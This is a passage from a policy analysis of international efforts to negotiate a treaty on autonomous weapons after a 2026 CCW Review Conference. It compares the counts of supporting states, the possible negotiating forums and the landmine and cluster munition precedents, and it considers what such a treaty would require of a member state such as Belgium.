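This is a better result than the one in 2006, when supporters of a ban on cluster munitions got only one more meeting of experts. But it could also make the expert group harder to leave, because a government that would rather not choose between the coalition and Washington can now reasonably say that the group should have until 2028.

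### How many states want a treaty

Reports on these talks give very different numbers of supporters, because they measure different things.

| States | What they did | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 163 | Voted in the First Committee for the CCW to negotiate an instrument | Løvold |
| 98 | Supported a binding protocol, or were open to one, at the Review Conference | Stop Killer Robots |
| About 12 | Backed the one-year deadline | Løvold |
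| 7 | Sponsored the one-year plan | Løvold |

The figure of 98 comes from *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published halfway through the conference by Stop Killer Robots, a campaign with an interest in a high count. Swiss press coverage quoted by Ziegler similarly reports that nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiating a binding ban. Løvold also cites a tally of 130 countries that have at some point signalled support for a new treaty.

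The 163 and the 98 come from different bodies. The CCW has 128 parties, so at least 35 of the governments that voted yes in New York don't belong to it and had no part in its decision. Some of the others may want an instrument that doesn't bind them. For both reasons, it would be wrong to quote 163 as the number of states ready to negotiate a ban.

The drop from 98 to about a dozen is more relevant to premise 3. The landmine and cluster munition treaties each began with a core group that set a short deadline and kept to it. Only about a dozen states would publicly support such a deadline for autonomous weapons, even in a forum where it had almost no chance of adoption. A preference for 2028 doesn't prove a lack of commitment, because some governments may have chosen Schialer's timetable because they thought two years was more realistic or because it had a better chance of consensus.

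A dozen states could be enough to lead a treaty on autonomous weapons. The core group on cluster munitions had seven members, and four of them, Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand, are among the seven sponsors of the one-year plan. In 2006 the core group had a member willing to hold the negotiations whether or not the major military powers agreed, but the coalition on autonomous weapons doesn't yet have such a member.

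### Where Garcia's four states stand

Austria best fits Garcia's idea of a champion state. It introduced the first resolution, hosted one of the international conferences and co-sponsored the one-year plan. Mexico is also among the seven, and both countries are among the 21 governments that tabled the UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). All 21 are small or middle states, from Brazil to Kiribati and San Marino.

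Costa Rica is also on the list, and it held its Belén conference eight months before Austria's first resolution. SGI (2024), a Buddhist organisation that campaigns for disarmament, reported that Costa Rica's ambassador, Maritza Chan, chaired the First Committee in 2024, when the second resolution passed. Costa Rica isn't one of the seven sponsors of the one-year plan.

Norway's role has shrunk the most. It clearly sides with the coalition, having called in the First Committee in October 2026 for "a strong negotiation mandate for prohibitions and regulations". But neither Norway nor Canada appears in the one-year plan or among the sponsors of the 2025 resolution as first tabled, though governments can add their names to a resolution later. Both countries once invited governments to treaty talks outside the CCW, but neither Løvold nor The New Indian Express reports any such invitation in November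 2026.

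## Whether a treaty without the major military powers would restrain autonomous weapons

A treaty that the United States and Russia refused to join would still bind its members and would affect what arms makers could sell them. It would have much less effect on the countries now fighting with autonomous weapons. The landmine and cluster munition treaties have worked well among states that feel safe, but much less well among those that fear Russia. Premise 4 therefore holds in a weaker form than Garcia's version.

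### Routes out of the CCW

Governments that want to avoid the CCW's consensus rule can negotiate a treaty in a stand-alone process, as they did for landmines and cluster munitions, or ask the UN General Assembly to convene negotiations, as it did for nuclear weapons. Human Rights Watch recommended either route in its 2022 study of alternatives to the CCW.

| | Stand-alone process | General Assembly mandate |
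|---|---|---|
| Who can block | No single state. A two-thirds vote settles disputes, and the hosts can limit full participation to states that accept the aim. | No single state, if the conference adopts a two-thirds rule. Opponents may attend and vote. |
| Who is likely to attend | Committed states, including some makers and users. Campaigners take a nearly equal part. | Any UN member. The first session on nuclear weapons drew 132 delegations, but the nuclear-armed states stayed away. Campaigners had no access to the final drafting. |
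| Time from launch to adopted text | About 11 months for landmines, 15 for cluster munitions | About seven months for nuclear weapons |

The seven months slightly overstate how quickly the General Assembly works, because three conferences and a working group had already prepared for the nuclear talks. But autonomous weapons have had twelve years of preparation, and states already have a text to start from. SIPRI (2025) advised every state that wants an instrument to build on the expert group's draft, whatever forum it prefers.

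The latest Assembly resolution sends the subject back to the CCW, so supporters would normally have to wait until autumn 2027 to ask for a conference. A conference that moved as fast as the nuclear talks would produce a treaty in mid-2028. A stand-alone process that opened early in 2027 and moved as fast as the one on cluster munitions would finish in spring 2028. Either route could produce a treaty before the expert group reports in November 2028.

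One advantage of the General Assembly is that it includes countries outside the CCW. On the last day of the Review Conference, Egypt's delegation shouted at the chair over the exclusion of these countries, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting. In the Assembly, Egypt would have a seat and a vote. A stand-alone process can also invite anyone, but it needs a host willing to organise it and help poorer delegations travel.

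Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) points to another, less familiar option inside the convention. Under Article 8, any party can propose a new protocol in writing, and if a majority agrees (currently 65 parties), the UN Secretary-General must call a conference open to all states. There may be enough votes, since *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), from the campaign's monitoring project Automated Decision Research, counted 70 parties ready to negotiate on the expert group's text as it stood before the final September session.

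Under Article 8, the United States and Russia could not prevent talks from starting, but they would have a strong legal argument for vetoing the resulting protocol. The article says the conference must adopt a protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which governments adopted by consensus in 1980. Some of the 70 states might also refuse to start talks if either country objected.

Løvold wrote after the conference that states serious about protecting people would have to pursue rules elsewhere, but named no government that had offered to lead on either outside route. One reason for the reluctance was that some CCW parties feared an outside process would look like an attempt to undermine talks they had asked for, as they had told Human Rights Watch privately by 2022. Human Rights Watch replied that the parties' 2019 guiding principles call the CCW "an appropriate framework", which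 leaves room for others.

### How autonomous weapons differ from mines and cluster munitions

In *How (not) to stop the killer robots* (2021), the political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer compared the campaign against autonomous weapons with earlier ones against blinding lasers, landmines and cluster munitions. They concluded that it had copied a strategy that didn't suit autonomous weapons. The earlier campaigns could ask governments to give up a particular kind of weapon, but autonomy is a function that an army can add to a drone, missile or gun turret it already owns.

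The campaign against autonomous weapons also has few victims to cite. *Landmine Monitor 2025*, the annual survey by the landmine campaign's research arm, recorded 6,279 people killed or injured by mines and other explosive remnants in 2024, most of them civilians. Nobody has a comparable count for autonomous weapons. A UN panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones were among the weapons used against retreating fighters in Libya, but it didn't establish that the drones had chosen their own targets or killed anyone.

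Campaigners often cite the civilian harm linked to military AI in Gaza and Iran. Much of that evidence concerns software that proposes targets to a person, who then approves the strike. A weapon fired that way is not an autonomous weapon system, so a treaty on autonomous weapons might not restrict the practice.

Rosert and Sauer also saw a danger in relying mainly on the argument that machines can't tell civilians from soldiers, since better machines might one day do so. They preferred to argue from human dignity that a machine should not decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. They advised the campaign to seek a rule requiring human control rather than a ban on a category of weapon.

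The campaign can reasonably reply that it now asks for something close to this. In August 2026 Stop Killer Robots called for rules on meaningful human control over autonomous weapons in general and for a ban on those that target people. Human Rights Watch adds a ban on systems that by their nature operate without such control. None of these rules depends on identifying a single object. But the expert group had not addressed the ban on targeting people, so the part of the programme that the public would most easily understand is the least developed in the talks.

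The landmine ban is also a closer precedent than Rosert and Sauer's contrast suggests. It defines an antipersonnel mine by what sets it off. A Claymore, which sprays steel balls in one direction, is lawful under the treaty when a soldier fires it by remote control and unlawful when a tripwire sets it off. So governments have already agreed on a rule that permits or forbids the same weapon depending on whether a person decides to fire it.

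However, software is harder to inspect than a tripwire. Inspectors can count mines in a depot and watch a demolition team blow them up. An army could make a lawful drone unlawful with a software update, and that army would hold the records showing who chose the target. A ban on targeting people might be somewhat easier to check, because specialists could examine a captured drone, if it was in good enough condition, to see whether its software was designed to recognise human beings.

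The biggest difference between landmines and autonomous weapons is their military value. Armies could give up landmines without losing much, but autonomy is becoming more useful, above all in Ukraine, where both sides jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot. A drone that can finish the attack without that link gets through when a piloted one may not. A government that signed a strict treaty would give up this way around its enemy's main defence.

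### What the earlier bans changed

*Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017), by the international relations scholar Adam Bower, gives the fullest defence of Garcia's claim that stigma affects states outside a treaty. Bower studied the mine ban and the International Criminal Court, both of which the United States, Russia and China declined to join. He argues that a treaty with many members sets a public standard by which allies and campaigners judge even the states that stay out. Outsiders who want a good reputation then change their conduct or feel obliged to explain why they haven't, even if they deny that the treaty legally binds them.

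American conduct on mines fits this well. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States is known to have used antipersonnel mines only once, in Afghanistan in 2002. It stopped producing them in the 1990s and became the largest donor to mine clearance. More than 50 countries once made antipersonnel mines, and *Landmine Monitor* now lists about a dozen that still do or that reserve the right to. According to Human Rights Watch, states had destroyed more than 55 million mines under the treaty by 2022, when 33 states remained outside it.

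Members of the cluster munitions treaty have an even cleaner record. They finished destroying their declared stocks in December 2023, and nobody has credibly reported use by any of them since 2008.

But American restraint on mines was only a policy, which Donald Trump loosened in 2020 and Joe Biden mostly restored in 2022. Biden then sent cluster munitions to Ukraine from July 2023 and approved antipersonnel mines for it in November 2024, although Ukraine was a party to the mine ban. Russia has used both weapons extensively since its full-scale invasion in 2022, and Ukraine has also used cluster munitions. Annual casualties from mines and explosive remnants fell to about 3,500 in 2013 but have since risen well above that. *Cluster Munition Monitor 2025*, the companion survey, counted at least 314 casualties from cluster munitions in 2024. Armed groups and old contamination account for many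 of the mine casualties, so the rise doesn't mean that member governments have resumed laying mines.

The withdrawals are worse news for Garcia, since they involve states that had accepted the ban in full.

| State | Treaty | Withdrawal took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Lithuania | Cluster munitions | 6 March 2025 |
| Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania | Landmines | 27 December 2025 |
| Finland | Landmines | 10 January 2026 |
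| Poland | Landmines | 20 February 2026 |

All five states border Russia (Lithuania and Poland through the Kaliningrad exclave), and all gave the Russian threat as their reason for withdrawing. Norway also borders Russia but stayed in the treaty. Ukraine announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the mine ban. The treaty has no provision for suspension, and if a state at war withdraws, the withdrawal doesn't take effect until the fighting ends.

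These departures don't refute Bower, whose argument is about states outside the treaties. Well over a hundred states have remained in each treaty, and the five governments had to defend their decision in public, as Bower would expect. But their citizens and allies had lived with the ban for years, and the governments still gave a military threat more weight than the stigma. If that can happen with landmines, governments facing a similar threat are unlikely to give up a weapon they think is getting better every year.

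### Why opponents prefer softer rules, and why some supporters want them in the room

Besides wanting to keep its freedom of action, the United States argues that humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, and that each state should apply that law through its own controls. Since 2012, the Pentagon has required commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), another summary of the Guardian's coverage, reports that the Pentagon has also set up a working group on autonomous weapons.

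Officials can revise voluntary guidelines as the technology changes, and governments can accept them without fearing that a badly drawn definition will outlaw an air defence system they rely on. A binding treaty might constrain states that obey the law and give an advantage to those that cheat, which is a serious worry because violations are hard to detect. In 2022 the United States and five other governments proposed principles and good practices, and Britain proposed a manual. Human Rights Watch objected that such documents would legitimise the weapons as long as armies followed the guidance.

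Russia goes further than the United States and opposes any new rules. Its delegates told the expert group in 2022 that these weapons, unlike soldiers, cannot panic. Cuba answered that the human capacity to panic might be a good thing. According to Bot Mutiny, diplomats told the Guardian in November 2026 that the Russians were filibustering while the Americans looked for wording that everyone could accept. This difference matters for the choice of forum, because it suggests that the United States might engage with a text that Russia would block whatever it contained.

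Some treaty supporters want to stay in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) because a rule that the main makers and users of autonomous weapons had accepted would cover far more weapons than one they had ignored. In June, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) asked states to use the Review Conference to launch negotiations on a new protocol. These supporters would like to repeat the example of the CCW's blinding laser protocol, but the mine protocol of 1996 is a warning that CCW negotiations can also produce weak rules.

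According to Human Rights Watch, more than half of the countries that stockpiled cluster munitions, and two-thirds of the producers and users, took part in the stand-alone talks. Many countries with something to give up therefore participated even though the talks were outside the CCW. But these are shares of countries, and a few absent countries can hold most of the weapons.

### If 98 states joined

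Suppose a treaty made outside the CCW required meaningful human control and banned systems that target people. If it were joined by all 98 states that Stop Killer Robots counted at the Review Conference as supporting a binding protocol, or open to one, at least 30 of the CCW's 128 parties would still be outside it.

Governments' positions at the conference roughly indicate which states a treaty would bind. The seven sponsors of the one-year plan, including Belgium and Brazil, would be members, but none of them is a leading maker or user of autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots says the supporters of negotiations include states with a declared military interest in these weapons, so some members would have something to give up.

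The United States, Russia and Israel would stay out of the treaty. The Guardian, as summarised by Bot Mutiny, also lists Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey as resisting binding law. The French and German positions are less clear, because Bot Mutiny reports that a month earlier both had joined 50 states in calling for a negotiating mandate. They may be willing to negotiate while hoping for a non-binding result.

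Ukraine, China and Iran all reportedly supported a protocol or were willing to accept one. Their membership would transform the treaty on paper, but China could sign and give up almost nothing if the text followed its own definition of the weapons to be banned. For years it has limited that definition to systems that meet several conditions, including that nobody can switch them off and that they change their own behaviour. Ukraine would be promising to restrict its drones while Russia promised nothing. Ukraine has already tried to suspend the mine ban, so few would expect it to keep that promise if the fighting went badly. All three might also prefer a CCW protocol to an outside treaty if only the protocol bound their rivals.

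A treaty would restrain the armed forces of a committed member such as Belgium, which also belongs to NATO. Belgium's defence ministry would have to write the treaty's requirements into its contracts. A firm selling it loitering munitions, drones that circle an area before diving on a target, would have to show that an operator can limit where and for how long they search and can call off an attack. The firm would also have to remove any function that selects people as targets.

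A treaty would affect sellers less than the ban on cluster munitions did. Textron, the last American company making cluster munitions, announced in 2016 that it would stop because orders had fallen. A drone maker could use the same airframe with different software to sell Belgium a restricted version and everyone else the full one. If enough members wrote similar contracts, the restricted version might become standard in Europe, but makers in Israel, Turkey and the United States would keep their other customers.

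Belgium would also have to stop exporting weapons that broke the treaty. Exports of finished weapons would be fairly easy to control, but cameras, processors and navigation software also have civilian uses, and banning all exports of them would be unworkable. Belgian parts could therefore still end up in weapons that the treaty barred Belgium from using.

Joint operations with states outside the treaty would be the hardest problem. In such operations, the cluster munitions treaty forbids its members to use the weapon themselves, or to expressly request it when the choice of munitions is entirely theirs. Under a similar clause, Belgian soldiers could call for American air support and accept whatever arrived, including an autonomous weapon. American cluster munitions bound for Ukraine crossed Germany, which is a party to the cluster munitions treaty, and the German government did not stop them.

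With autonomous weapons, an ally can contribute much more directly to an attack than by letting a shipment through. A Belgian surveillance drone might supply the data that an American weapon used to select its target, without any Belgian knowing how the data would be used. If the treaty treated this as forbidden assistance, Belgium would have to withhold intelligence from its main ally, and other NATO governments would probably refuse to join. Allowing it would keep those governments in the treaty, but members could then help with attacks that they had promised never to carry out themselves.
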